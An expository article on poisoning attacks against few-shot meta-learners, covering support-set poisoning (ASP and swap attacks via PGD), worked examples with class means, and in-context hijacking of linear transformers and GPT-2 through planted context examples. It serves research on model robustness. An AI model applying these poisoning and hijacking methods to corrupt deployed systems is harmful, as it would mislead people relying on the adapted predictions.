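# Attacks on amortized inference: how learned adaptation procedures can be manipulated through the examples they adapt to

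## What an amortized meta-learner does with a new task

An amortized meta-learner is a neural network that takes a small labelled dataset for a new task and returns a predictor for that task in one forward pass, with no further training. Attacks on amortized inference alter this dataset, and the right changes can corrupt the predictor, making its predictions wrong even on inputs the attacker never touched.

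The makers of an ordinary image classifier, by contrast, collect a large labelled dataset and adjust the network's parameters θ, often many millions of numbers, until the network labels most of the images correctly. They then leave θ fixed. The finished classifier maps an image x to a probability for each class in the training data. An attacker who can change only the inputs usually has to corrupt predictions one at a time, and an owner who wants to add a class has to gather more images and train the network again.

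Few-shot learning is meant to avoid that second round of training. The system has to recognise classes that its training data lacked, from perhaps one or five labelled images of each. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) points out that retraining on so few images would overfit badly, so the network would fit those images and fail on others. Few-shot learning is most appealing where labelled data are expensive. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2022) cites work on glaucoma diagnosis, skin disease and clinical risk assessment, all areas where a confident wrong answer does harm.

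### The support set and the adaptation step

A few-shot learning task has two parts. The support set D_S = {(x_1, y_1), …, (x_N, y_N)} contains the few labelled examples from which the system adapts. The queries x* are unlabelled inputs from the same classes, which the system must then classify. A "5-way 1-shot" task has five classes and one support image per class.

Developers prepare a system for such tasks by training it on many of them. In each round, called an "episode", they pick some classes at random from a large dataset and split the images of those classes into a support set and a query set. The system adapts to the support set, and the developers measure its loss (a number that grows as the predictions get worse) on the query set. They then adjust the system's parameters to lower that loss. The classes in the final test do not appear in training, so the system carries over a way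 of adapting rather than a memory of particular classes.

Oldewage and colleagues describe the procedure with two functions. In the adaptation step, the meta-learner g maps the support set to task-specific parameters, ψ = g(D_S). The classifier f then uses these parameters to make a prediction, f(x*, ψ), for each query x*. The classifier uses the same ψ for every query in the task, so an attacker might prefer to corrupt D_S rather than individual queries.

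### Three designs for the adaptation step

Prototypical Networks are the simplest case. A trained network h, the embedding, turns each image into a vector. For each class k the system averages the vectors of the support images S_k that carry that label, which gives a prototype:

c_k = (1/|S_k|) Σ h(x_i), summed over the images in S_k

It then gives a query a probability for each class that falls off with the squared Euclidean distance d between the query's vector and the prototype:

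p(y = k | x*) = exp(−d(h(x*), c_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(h(x*), c_j))

Snell and colleagues show that this amounts to a linear classifier. Expanding −‖h(x*) − c_k‖² gives −‖h(x*)‖² + 2c_k·h(x*) − ‖c_k‖². The first term is the same for all classes and cancels, so class k has weights 2c_k and bias −‖c_k‖². Those weights and biases are ψ. Even without an attack, the method reached only 49.4% accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks and 68.2% with five shots on *mini*ImageNet, a benchmark of 100 classes of small colour photographs. Guessing would give 20%.

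Whether Prototypical Networks count as a learned adaptation procedure is partly a matter of definition. *IPEC* (2026), a few-shot learning paper that describes them in the same form, credits them with avoiding "the need for learning a meta-learner", since they classify using only distances. The averaging is a fixed rule, but the embedding is trained over many episodes so that averages of a few vectors represent classes well. The distinction matters for attacks because a weakness in the averaging would exist without any learned adaptation, while a weakness in the embedding might resemble the weakness of ordinary classifiers.

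VERSA, from *Meta-Learning Probabilistic Inference For Prediction* (Gordon, Bronskill and colleagues, 2018), uses the same kind of shared feature extractor but replaces the average with a second network. This amortization network pools the feature vectors of all the support images in one class, in a way that works for any number of images in any order. It then outputs a mean and a variance for the class's bias and for each number in its weight vector. ψ is therefore a probability distribution, and the prediction averages over several draws from it. The system runs the network once per class and stacks the results into a complete linear classifier. Because each class's weights depend only on that class's own examples, VERSA can handle tasks with any number of classes.

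It also limits what a corrupted image can affect. In both Prototypical Networks and VERSA, changing a support image of a cat alters the weights for "cat" but not those for "dog", though it can still change whether a query is classified as a cat or a dog.

CNAPs (conditional neural adaptive processes) do not have this separation. Requeima, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Flexible Multi-Task Classification Using Conditional Neural Adaptive Processes*, wanted a system that could move between very different sorts of image, such as photographs and handwritten characters, and argued that the features themselves then have to change with the task. Changing all of them from a few examples would be slow and would overfit. So they kept a pre-trained image network (a ResNet18, a standard design of modest size) fixed and inserted layers that scale and shift its intermediate outputs:

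FiLM(f_i; γ_i, β_i) = γ_i f_i + β_i

Here f_i is one feature map, a grid of numbers showing where a pattern occurs in the image, and γ_i and β_i are two task-specific numbers. The FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation) parameters make up less than 0.7% of the model's parameters.

Adaptation begins with a set encoder, which processes every support image and pools the results into one vector that describes the task. Small adaptation networks turn this vector into the FiLM parameters γ and β for each layer. In the full version, the values for deeper layers also depend on the adjusted shallower layers' outputs for the support images. The support images then pass through the adjusted image network, and another network, much like VERSA's, outputs the linear classifier's weights class by class. A change to one support image can therefore affect ψ both through its own class's weights and through the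 FiLM parameters, which alter the features of every image in the task.

Requeima and colleagues first train the image network as an ordinary classifier on a large dataset, then freeze it and train only the adaptation networks on episodes. When they trained everything together, the results were worse. They suspect that the image network, which has far more capacity, learned to perform all the tasks without adaptation, leaving the adaptation networks with nothing useful to learn.

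Simple CNAPs keeps the FiLM adaptation and drops the network that produces the classifier weights. Bateni, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Few-Shot Visual Classification*, classify instead by distance to the class means, as in Prototypical Networks, but with a different distance. Theirs is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how widely, and in which directions, each class's examples spread:

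d_k(z, μ_k) = ½ (z − μ_k)ᵀ Q_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k), with Q_k = λ_k Σ_k + (1 − λ_k) Σ + βI

Here z is the query's feature vector, μ_k is the mean of class k, Σ_k is the covariance of the support examples in that class, Σ is the covariance of the whole support set, and I is the identity matrix. The fixed term βI keeps Q_k invertible (this β is unrelated to the FiLM shift). The weight λ_k is n_k/(n_k + 1) for a class with n_k examples, so the estimate gives more weight to the class's own covariance as n_k grows. The change removed 788,485 trained parameters and raised average accuracy over 13 image datasets from 65.9% to 72.2%.

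The literature describes Simple CNAPs inconsistently. In their main experiments, Oldewage and colleagues attack a model they call Simple CNAPs, and they describe its final stage as a Prototypical Networks classifier with Euclidean distance. But Bateni and colleagues, who introduced Simple CNAPs, define it by its Mahalanobis distance, and *Enhancing Few-Shot Image Classification with Unlabelled Examples* (2020), which extends the method, describes it the same way. The original paper includes squared Euclidean distance only as an alternative that performed worse, averaging 69.6%.

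The accuracy figures suggest that the attacked model is described correctly but named imprecisely. Before any attack, it averaged 69.8% over the same 13 datasets (a plain mean of the reported values), almost exactly what the Euclidean version scored. On traffic signs, where the choice of distance matters a good deal, it reached 67.9%, against 68.5% for the Euclidean version and 73.5% for the Mahalanobis version. Oldewage and colleagues also trained it with the code for the original CNAPs. This isn't proof, since a poorer training run of the Mahalanobis version could produce similar averages, but it seems safest to treat their results as applying to FiLM adaptation followed by Euclidean class means. In the published Simple CNAPs, the support set also determines the covariance matrices, so an attacker could distort those too, which might make the attack easier or harder.

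### What "amortized" means, and why MAML is only partly so

The best-known alternative to these designs adapts by ordinary training, only very little of it. In MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced, the system starts each task from the same parameters θ and takes one or a few gradient steps on the support set:

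θ′ = θ − α ∇_θ L(f_θ, D_S)

The loss L measures how badly the current network labels the support examples, the gradient gives the direction in which L rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Meta-training chooses the starting point θ so that the network does well on queries after the step. Only the starting point is learned, and plain gradient descent converts the examples into new parameters.

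CNAPs and VERSA have no such rule at test time. Requeima and colleagues use "amortization" to mean using function approximators to map training data directly to the desired parameters. The word comes from accounting, where it means spreading a cost over time. Finding good parameters normally requires an optimization or a long run of random sampling for each dataset. An amortized method does the heavy computation once, during training, and then handles each new dataset with a forward pass.

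A more exact definition follows from the way Gordon and colleagues set up the training problem. Let q_φ(y* | x*, D) be the prediction that a network with parameters φ makes for query x* given dataset D. Training looks for the φ that minimises

E[ −log q_φ(y* | x*, D) ]

where the average runs over tasks, their datasets and their queries. Inference is amortized when φ then stays fixed and the network returns an answer for any new D by evaluation alone, with no optimization or sampling procedure run specially for that D. Gordon and colleagues show that minimising this average also brings the network's predictions as close as possible, on average over tasks, to those that exact Bayesian inference would give. (Bayesian inference starts from a prior probability for each possible explanation and updates it in the light of the data.)

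Prototypical Networks are also amortized on this definition. Gordon and colleagues recover them as a special case in which the function from examples to classifier weights is an average. They class MAML as "semi-amortized" because its tasks share a learned starting point and step size, but each task still needs at least one optimization step. MAML is therefore a useful comparison. If an attack works equally well on MAML and on CNAPs, replacing optimization with a learned map can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect, though, because MAML's starting point is itself trained for fast adaptation.

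The training objective rewards answers that are good on average across datasets like those in training. It does not directly limit how bad the answer can be on a dataset that rarely occurs, and an attacker can choose such a dataset.

Amortization is also used outside image classification. Scientists often have a simulator that turns parameters into data (for example, the masses of two merging black holes into a gravitational-wave signal) and want to infer the probable parameters from an observation. Neural posterior estimation trains a network to do this. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which is to draw parameters θ (in this field, the quantities to infer, not a network's weights) from the prior, simulate data x from them, and train a network q(θ | x) to minimise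 the average of −log q(θ | x) over the simulated pairs. The network can then return an approximate posterior, the updated distribution over the parameters, for any new observation, orders of magnitude faster than a conventional sampler. The observation corresponds to the support set, but the posterior is the final output rather than a step towards labelling queries.

Transformers that learn from examples in their input also fit the definition. Researchers can train a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on sequences that each contain several input–output pairs from one task followed by a query. The pairs, called the context, are the support set. The trained network takes the context and the query and returns a prediction while its weights stay fixed. This matches the general form that Gordon and colleagues give, which maps a dataset and a test input to a predictive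 distribution. The network produces no separate ψ to inspect, because whatever it extracts from the examples stays in its internal activations. Language models trained on ordinary text fit the definition less neatly, since their training doesn't use an explicit collection of tasks with known right answers.

### Evasion, poisoning and the search for a damaging change

Security researchers classify attacks on machine learning by when they happen. An evasion attack changes an input that a trained model has to classify, while a poisoning attack changes the data from which a model learns. Both terms are standard. The OECD's summary of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks as the categories for predictive AI.

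Few-shot learning slightly blurs the line between evasion and poisoning. An attack on the support set resembles evasion because the network's own parameters no longer change by the time the support set arrives, but the system still learns the task from that set. Oldewage and colleagues count such an attack as poisoning, while stressing that it happens after meta-training has finished. They define a query attack as one that perturbs a single query to get that query wrong, and adversarial support poisoning, or a support attack, as one that perturbs support images to degrade predictions on queries in general.

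Both kinds normally work under a perturbation budget ε, the most that the attacker may change any single input value, such as a pixel value in an image. The budget is a proxy for human inspection, since a person looking at the image would notice nothing wrong if ε is small enough. Budgets are easy to misread because papers use different scales. Oldewage and colleagues store pixel values between −1 and 1 and define ε as a fraction of that range, so ε = 0.1 permits a change of 0.2 in either direction. On a scale of 0 to 255, their smallest budget, 0.05, is about 13 brightness levels.

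Within the budget the attacker still has to find a change that does damage, and random noise seldom does much. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. For a query attack it starts from the original image plus a little random noise and repeats one update:

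x ← Π_ε( x + η · sign(∇_x L) )

The sign of the gradient ∇_x L at each pixel shows whether raising that pixel's value would raise or lower the loss. The attacker changes every pixel by a small step η in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection Π_ε then brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε from its original value back within that limit. After perhaps 50 or 100 rounds, the image looks much the same, but the loss is usually far higher. A support attack runs the same search over several support images at once, backpropagating through g to compute the gradient.

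PGD has become the standard benchmark attack for testing defences, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes. A successful run proves that a damaging change exists within the budget, but a failed run doesn't rule one out, because a better search might find one.

### Who could alter a support set

A support attack requires some control over the examples a deployed system adapts to. Oldewage and colleagues consider a trained meta-learner running as a service, where customers send a support set and then queries. A user who poisons a support set for private use harms nobody else, so the attack is a concern when other people rely on the adapted predictor. For example, one member of a hospital department could upload the reference images for a classifier that the whole department uses.

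A data supplier is in a stronger position. Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, assume an attacker who replaces all the support images of one class after the model is deployed, so that the model mislabels later images of that class. The victim then unknowingly uses the poisoned images in a task. Since this attacker can't predict which other classes will be in the task, Tan and colleagues redraw them at random in every round of the PGD search, which favours changes that work whichever classes appear alongside the poisoned one.

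Someone who contributes a few labelled images to a shared collection controls less of the support set. Oldewage and colleagues use support sets of up to 500 images. They consider it unlikely that an attacker could alter all of them, so their main experiment poisons only a fifth of the images in each class. The contributor's images also have to pass any checks the collector makes. The practical reason for studying small perturbations with correct labels, even though mislabelling the images would be far simpler, is that a reviewer can easily catch a cat labelled "dog".

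These threat models assume that the attacker has certain access, and neither paper documents such an attack on a working system. The threat models differ in what the attacker must know. Tan and colleagues assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model's weights, architecture and support set. That is plausible when the developer has published the weights, but much less so for a private service. An attacker without such access can compute the poisoned images on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that they also work on the target.

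## What formal analysis shows about attacks on the adaptation step

An attacker with white-box access can write the search for a damaging change as an optimization problem. The form of this problem depends on whether the attacker changes a query, the support set, or the training data of an ordinary classifier. Comparing the three shows what an attacker gains by targeting the adaptation step, and which of those gains depend on the adaptation being learned.

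### Three optimization problems

In a query attack the system has already adapted, so ψ = g(D_S) is a constant. The attacker looks for a change δ to one query x* that raises the loss on that query:

max over δ of L( f(x* + δ, ψ), y* ), with no pixel changed by more than ε

The result is one altered image and, if the search succeeds, one wrong answer.

A support attack leaves the queries alone and puts the change inside g. Oldewage and colleagues give the attacker a "seed query set", a collection of labelled images from the task's classes, and maximise the loss on all of them together:

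max over δ of Σ_m L( f(x*_m, g(D_S + δ)), y*_m ), with the same limit on every pixel

Here D_S + δ is the support set after the attacker adds a perturbation δ_i to each image x_i they control, without changing the labels. The seed queries stand in for the queries the system will receive later, which the attacker never alters and need not have seen.

Poisoning an ordinary classifier is harder to write down, because the victim has not yet trained the model. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, consider an attacker who wants a particular image x^t to receive a wrong label y^adv and who can perturb a small part of the training set:

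min over Δ of L( F(x^t, θ(Δ)), y^adv ), where θ(Δ) minimises (1/N) Σ_i L( F(x_i + Δ_i, θ), y_i ) over θ

This is a "bilevel" problem, meaning that one optimization contains another. The outer one chooses the perturbations Δ, and the inner one is the victim's whole training run. An amortized meta-learner replaces the inner minimization with a function that anyone can evaluate, which reduces the problem to a support attack with a single target.

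In *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) studied how to poison trained few-shot classifiers before Oldewage and colleagues, who describe their own attack as the first to do so, to their knowledge. The earlier paper attacked three kinds of meta-learner: MAML, Prototypical Networks and SNAIL, an attention-based network that reads the support examples as a sequence. Unlike Oldewage and colleagues, Xu, Li and colleagues use the clean support images as the seed queries, so the attacker needs no extra labelled data. They also try to alter as few images as possible, reasoning that a reviewer inspects a set of images rather than a single one. In a targeted variant, the attacker maximises the loss only on queries from one class, such as cats, to spoil what the system learns about that class.

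### What the attacker gains from a trained adaptation step

The largest practical gain is in computing gradients. By the chain rule, the effect of support image x_i on the loss is

∂L/∂x_i = (∂L/∂ψ) · (∂ψ/∂x_i)

In an amortized meta-learner, g is a stack of differentiable layers. One forward pass gives ψ, and one backward pass gives the exact derivative of a loss with respect to every support image. Episodic training already backpropagates the query loss through g to update the network's weights. The attacker continues the backpropagation to the pixels of the support images.

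MAML is also vulnerable to this attack, but the attack takes more computation. MAML adapts by gradient steps, so ∂θ′/∂x_i contains the second derivative −α ∂²L/∂θ∂x_i, and each additional step lengthens the calculation. With only a few steps, it is still practical to compute the exact gradient.

Ordinary training takes thousands of steps, and this has shaped poisoning research from the start. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, early attacks on classical models required an inner problem that the attacker could solve exactly. For neural networks, researchers turned in 2017 to "back-gradient descent", which approximates training by several gradient steps and differentiates back through them. This used so much memory that they crafted the poisoned samples one at a time. Another survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), describes a procedure that trains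 the model on the current poisoned data until it reaches a local minimum, updates the poisoned data against the new model, and repeats.

Early attempts to poison neural networks worked so poorly that the inventors of back-gradient descent thought these networks were more resilient to poisoning than other learning algorithms, according to *MetaPoison* (2020). *MetaPoison* overturned this view by using correctly labelled images to poison networks that the victim trained from scratch. Its method came from meta-learning. Like MAML, it differentiates through a couple of gradient steps, and it repeats this for 24 models at different stages of training. Geiping and colleagues estimate that the method requires roughly 8,900 epochs, or passes over the training data.

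Geiping and colleagues found a method that needs much less computation. They hold a trained network fixed and perturb the poison images until their training gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient that would train the network to give x^t the wrong label. A network trained on those images then tends to learn that wrong label. The search takes about as long as one epoch, and it succeeded on ImageNet, a very large image collection, with changes to 0.1% of the training images. The attacker still has to rely on an approximation to the training run, whereas a support attacker can differentiate the real adaptation step.

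Geiping's attacker also has to act before training, without knowing the network's random starting weights or the order in which the victim will present the images. A support attacker targets a network that is already trained. With its weights, they can run g on the poisoned set, see which ψ it produces and measure the damage across many queries before submitting anything.

An attacker also has more influence when a class has few examples, because each one carries more weight. In a Prototypical Network, moving one embedded example shifts the class mean by 1/|S_k| of the distance moved, where |S_k| is the number of examples in the class. That is the whole distance with one example, a fifth with five, and a thousandth with a thousand. This advantage comes from averaging a small number of values, and would exist without learned adaptation.

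### The ASP algorithm and the swap attack

Adversarial support poisoning (ASP) applies projected gradient descent to the support images. In Oldewage and colleagues' algorithm, the attacker starts with the usual random noise, then repeats three steps for a fixed number of rounds, such as 100.

1. Run g on the whole support set, clean images included, to obtain ψ.
2. Use ψ to classify the seed queries, and compute the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the classifier gives the correct labels a low probability.
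3. Backpropagate this loss through f and g to the pixels of the controlled images, and update those pixels within the budget and the valid range of pixel values.

The attacker reruns the adaptation step every round, so each update takes into account how the previous ones changed the classifier. All the images share one loss, so the search can find changes that work only in combination. But the clean images stay the same throughout, so the perturbations may work better alongside them than alongside other images.

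In the swap attack, the attacker lets the system adapt to the clean support set, holds the resulting ψ fixed, and runs an ordinary query attack on a set of labelled queries. The attacker then submits the perturbed queries as support images, still with their correct labels. The gradients pass through the adapted classifier but not through the adaptation step, so the attack takes less computation.

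The swap attack looks weaker than ASP. Each perturbed image fools a classifier that learned from clean data, but the search doesn't measure how a classifier will perform after learning from the perturbed images. Oldewage and colleagues introduced the swap attack as a baseline and expected ASP to beat it easily. A small example shows why they might have expected this and why the swap attack can still do a lot of harm.

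### A worked example with class means

Suppose the embedding places every image at a point on a line, with images of class A at 0 and images of class B at 4. The support set has five examples of each class, and the system gives each query the label of the nearer class mean. Without an attack, accuracy is 100%.

Now the attacker moves one A example by +25. The mean of A becomes (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 25)/5 = 5. Queries from A are still at 0, which is closer to B's mean of 4, so the system misclassifies all of them. Queries from B are at B's mean, so the system classifies them correctly. If the two classes are equally common, accuracy is 50%.

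Suppose the attacker instead moves one B example by −25, from 4 to −21. The mean of B becomes (4 + 4 + 4 + 4 − 21)/5 = −1. Queries from B, at 4, are now 4 away from A's mean and 5 away from B's, so the system labels them A and accuracy is again 50%.

If the attacker makes both changes, A's mean is at 5 and B's is at −1. Every query is then nearer to the other class's mean, so accuracy falls to 0%.

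| Change to the support set | Mean of A | Mean of B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| One A example by +25 | 5 | 4 | 50% |
| One B example by −25 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Both | 5 | −1 | 0% |

The last row shows how an attack can push accuracy below chance. With two classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy. An attacker who destroyed the information in the support set, for instance by putting both class means at the same point, would reduce the classifier to guessing. To reach 0%, the classifier must still separate the two classes perfectly but give each the wrong label. Oldewage and colleagues report white-box attacks that make predictions worse than chance, which random damage to the classifier would not normally do.

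In the table, the effects of the two changes add up. With smaller shifts, their combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate ones. If the attacker moves one A example by +11, A's mean becomes 2.2. Queries at 0 are still closer to 2.2 than to 4, so accuracy stays at 100%. Moving only one B example by −11 puts B's mean at 1.8 and also leaves accuracy at 100%. With both changes, A's mean is above B's, and accuracy falls to 0%. An attacker who tried the changes one at a time and looked only at accuracy would discard both.

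Changes to examples within a class can also reinforce each other. Suppose the attacker can move each example by at most 5. Moving a single A example then shifts A's mean to 1, which does nothing, while moving all five in the same direction shifts it to 5. If some moved left and others right, the shifts would cancel. ASP avoids this in a Prototypical Network because the derivative of the loss with respect to each embedded example of class k is (1/|S_k|) ∂L/∂c_k. This derivative is the same for every example in the class, so ASP pushes them all in the same direction.

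The swap attack does just as well here. Within the budget, a query attack can move an A image towards B's side as far as 5, and a B image as far as −1. Putting five of these attacked images from each class into the support set gives means of 5 and −1, and an accuracy of 0%. The result could be different with many classes, because a query attack might push one picture of a cat towards "dog" and another towards "fox", and the average of the two would move less than either.

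The embedding shifts in this example are exaggerated for clarity. A move of 25 is more than six times the distance between the classes, and a barely visible change to one photograph is unlikely to produce a shift that large. Real attacks combine smaller shifts across many images and many dimensions. Real classes are also spread out. If the B queries were scattered around 4, moving the mean for A to 5 would cause all those above 4.5 to be classified as A, so altering examples of A would also damage recognition of B. Xu and colleagues similarly report that changing a few teaching images from one class could make the adapted model fail on another. Damage can also spread between classes through FiLM layers, which all the classes share.

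None of this required a learned adaptation step, since the class mean is a fixed rule. If the system used each class's median instead, moving one example out of five would leave the medians at 0 and 4.

### One replaced example controls a linear transformer

For one very simple model, the attacker doesn't need to search for an attack. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) study "hijacking attacks", in which the attacker replaces examples in a transformer's context to force a chosen output y_bad for a given query. They place no limit on the size of the change.

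Their tasks are linear regressions. For each task, they draw a hidden weight vector w at random, draw inputs x_i from a Gaussian distribution, and set noiseless labels y_i = w·x_i. The model receives M of these pairs and a query x_query, and should return w·x_query. Its input is a matrix E with one column (x_i, y_i) per example and a last column (x_query, 0), where the zero marks the missing label.

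The model is a single layer of linear self-attention, which is the attention layer of an ordinary transformer without the softmax (the step that turns attention scores into positive weights that sum to one). With two trained matrices W_PV and W_KQ, it computes

f(E) = E + W_PV E · (Eᵀ W_KQ E)/M

and the prediction is the bottom-right entry of the result, where the zero was.

Multiplying this out gives terms in three sums over the examples: Σ x_i x_iᵀ, Σ y_i x_i and Σ y_i². Anwar and colleagues build on a proof by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett that, from a suitable starting point, training keeps the entries that multiply Σ x_i x_iᵀ and Σ y_i² at zero. The prediction reduces to

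ŷ = (1/M) Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ W x_query

where W is a matrix that combines the remaining trained entries.

The trained layer adapts to a task as a linear model would by taking one step of gradient descent on the examples. If the linear model's weights start at zero, its mean squared loss, (1/2M) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)², has the initial gradient −(1/M) Σ y_i x_i. One step against this gradient, with the matrix Wᵀ in place of a single step size, gives the weights w₁ = Wᵀ (1/M) Σ y_i x_i. The model's prediction, w₁·x_query, equals ŷ, so w₁ plays the role of ψ.

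Theorem 4.1 follows in a few lines. Let the attacker replace one pair, say the first, with (x_adv, y_adv), and write R = Σ_{i≥2} y_i x_iᵀ W x_query for what the remaining pairs contribute. Then

ŷ = ( y_adv · x_advᵀ W x_query + R ) / M

Setting this equal to y_bad and solving for the adversarial label gives

y_adv = ( M·y_bad − R ) / ( x_advᵀ W x_query )

The solution exists unless the denominator is zero. Since W is not zero and the two inputs are random Gaussian draws, that happens with probability zero. The attacker can thus use a perfectly typical x_adv and obtain any output by choosing its label. Alternatively they can keep any label other than zero and choose the input:

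x_adv = ( M·y_bad − R ) / ( y_adv ‖W x_query‖² ) · W x_query

The result holds at every moment of training as well as in the limit of infinite training, so more training doesn't remove the weakness.

The theorem concerns one query, but the attack also affects every later query, because they all use the same w₁. If W is invertible, the attacker can turn the model into any linear predictor by replacing a single example. To set w₁ to a chosen weight vector v, they pick the false pair so that y_adv x_adv = M (Wᵀ)⁻¹ v − Σ_{i≥2} y_i x_i.

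Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional, W = 1, and there are four pairs, each with x = 1 and y = 2. For a query at x = 1, the clean prediction is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2. To get 10 instead, the attacker changes one label to y_adv = 4·10 − 6 = 34, which gives (34 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 10. A different nonzero value of W would change the required label but would not prevent the attack.

A label of 34 among labels of 2 is easy to notice, whereas the image attacks must keep every pixel close to its original value. The change the theorem requires also grows with the number of examples. Moving the prediction by 8 takes a change of 4 × 8 = 32 with four pairs, and 3,200 with 400. A smaller change is therefore enough when the dataset is small, as with class means. Anwar and colleagues also hijacked GPT-2-style transformers, but they used gradient search, and the theorem does not extend to those models.

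### Least squares has the same weakness, and the median does not

Ordinary least squares, a fitting rule that was not learned from data, makes the same wrong prediction as the transformer. It picks the line that minimises the sum of squared errors, and for the four pairs with one label set to 34, that line has slope Σxy/Σx² = 40/4 = 10.

Changing a single label can control the least-squares prediction because, as Anwar and colleagues point out, the prediction is linear in the labels. It equals ŷ = Σ a_i y_i, where the coefficients a_i depend only on the inputs. If a_i isn't zero, an attacker can change the prediction to y_bad by adding (y_bad − ŷ)/a_i to y_i. The same argument applies to every rule that is linear in the labels, however the rule was produced.

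The median of the labels 34, 2, 2 and 2 is still 2, and would be even if the attacker had written 1,000,000 instead of 34. Here, false labels can't move the median until the attacker controls half of the examples, as in 34, 34, 2 and 2, where the median is 18. The weakness to a false label therefore comes from the learning rule, whether or not that rule was itself learned. A programmer who wrote the single gradient step by hand would get a system that behaves identically.

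Least squares and the one-step rule respond differently to changes in the inputs. Suppose the attacker must keep the label at 2 and can change only that example's x. The one-step rule gives 10 when x = 17, since (6 + 34)/4 = 10. Least squares gives 40/(3 + 289), or about 0.14. No choice of x makes it return more than about 2.15, because x² in the denominator outgrows x in the numerator. In higher dimensions, too, altering one example's inputs can change the least-squares prediction only by a bounded amount if the other examples determine a unique fit. The half of Theorem 4.1 about inputs therefore fails for least squares, and the weakness to changed inputs is specific to taking a single gradient step.

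A bounded effect can still be large. When Anwar and colleagues used gradient search with a fixed number of steps to attack least squares directly, altering one example's inputs worked much better than altering one label.

The median also makes hand-designed methods look somewhat better than they are, because it is easy to define in one dimension. Anwar and colleagues note that designing efficient regression methods that tolerate corrupted data proved surprisingly hard, with significant progress only in the last decade or so. A transformer with more layers might in principle learn a rule that ignores outliers, but the rule would not help it during training, because the training tasks here contain no noise or false labels.

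### Hijacking a linear classifier with correct examples

Theorem 4.1 requires a false or extreme example. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, ask what happens when every example is true. They start from a known quirk of language models. GPT-2 correctly names tennis as Rafael Nadal's best sport, but it switches to basketball if the prompt repeats enough times that he is not good at basketball. The smallest version, with 12 layers, switched after two repetitions, the 24-layer version after eight, and the 36-layer version after eleven.

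The model is a classification task in which the true classifier is a unit vector w* and the label of x is the sign of w*·x. The vectors w* vary from task to task around an average direction β*, so a network can do fairly well by using a memorized β* and can improve by learning from the context. The attacker projects the query onto the true class boundary to get a point x_⊥, which matches the query except in the one direction that decides the label. The attacker then gives x_⊥ the label opposite to the query's. A point slightly beyond the boundary would really have that label, so the example is correct in the limit. The context consists only of N copies of this example.

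Li and colleagues show that a linear transformer with K layers can carry out K steps of gradient descent on its context, from any starting vector. They then derive the starting vector and step size that give the lowest average error on clean contexts of n examples. The best starting vector is cβ*, a multiple of the average direction, and the best step size α is of order 1/(nK), ignoring logarithmic factors. They assume, but do not prove, that a well-trained transformer ends up with these values.

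The score that the hijacked model gives the query then has a closed form. For a query whose correct label is +1, at distance σ from the boundary, it is

s = cσ(w*·β*) − 1 + r · (1 + c x_⊥·β*), where r = (1 − αN‖x_⊥‖²)^K

and the answer is right when s is positive. The quantity r measures how little the model has learned from the context. With no hijacking examples r = 1, and s is simply the score from memory. As N grows, r shrinks towards zero and the model comes to fit the hijacking examples perfectly. The score is then cσ(w*·β*) − 1, which is negative unless the query lies well away from the boundary.

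To see how depth affects robustness, let cσ(w*·β*) = 0.36 and x_⊥·β* = 0, so that s = r − 0.64. In Li and colleagues' proof the optimal step size is log(n/d)/(2nK), where d is the number of input dimensions, so the total a = αKN‖x_⊥‖² doesn't depend on depth, and r = (1 − a/K)^K. The answer flips when a passes 0.36 with one layer, 0.40 with two, and about 0.45 with arbitrarily many. Since a is proportional to N, two layers tolerate 11% more hijacking examples than one, and unlimited depth tolerates 24% more. Smaller steps help because each is computed from the error left by the previous one.

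This benefit is real but modest, and for these values it would be nearly the same for 12 layers as for 36. It seems unlikely to explain the jump from two repetitions to eleven in GPT-2, where the larger models also have more parameters per layer and may store the fact better.

The general theorem has a similar limitation, because it gives only an upper bound on the error rate. The bound is c₁ − c₂(1 − Θ̃(Nd/(nK)))^K, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants and Θ̃ hides constant and logarithmic factors. It rises with the number of hijacking examples and falls with depth and with the length of the training contexts. A decrease in the bound doesn't prove that the error decreases, though the deeper linear transformers that Li and colleagues trained were more accurate under attack.

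The number of examples in each training context, n, affects how much an attacker can do. The model learns to take steps of order 1/n and keeps that step size at test time however many examples arrive, so a model trained on long contexts gives each hijacking example little weight. Li and colleagues prove that when N is small enough compared with n, the error rate barely exceeds that of memory alone. The small steps would presumably also make the model slow to learn from a short, honest context.

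*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) also derives a benefit of size for linear-attention transformers. The largest disturbance the model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, and the number of extra examples needed to preserve performance grows with the square of the disturbance. But the disturbance here is an adversarial shift in the task itself, so these results do not cover an attacker who replaces one example and leaves the task unchanged, which is all that Theorem 4.1 requires.

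## White-box experiments on few-shot image classifiers

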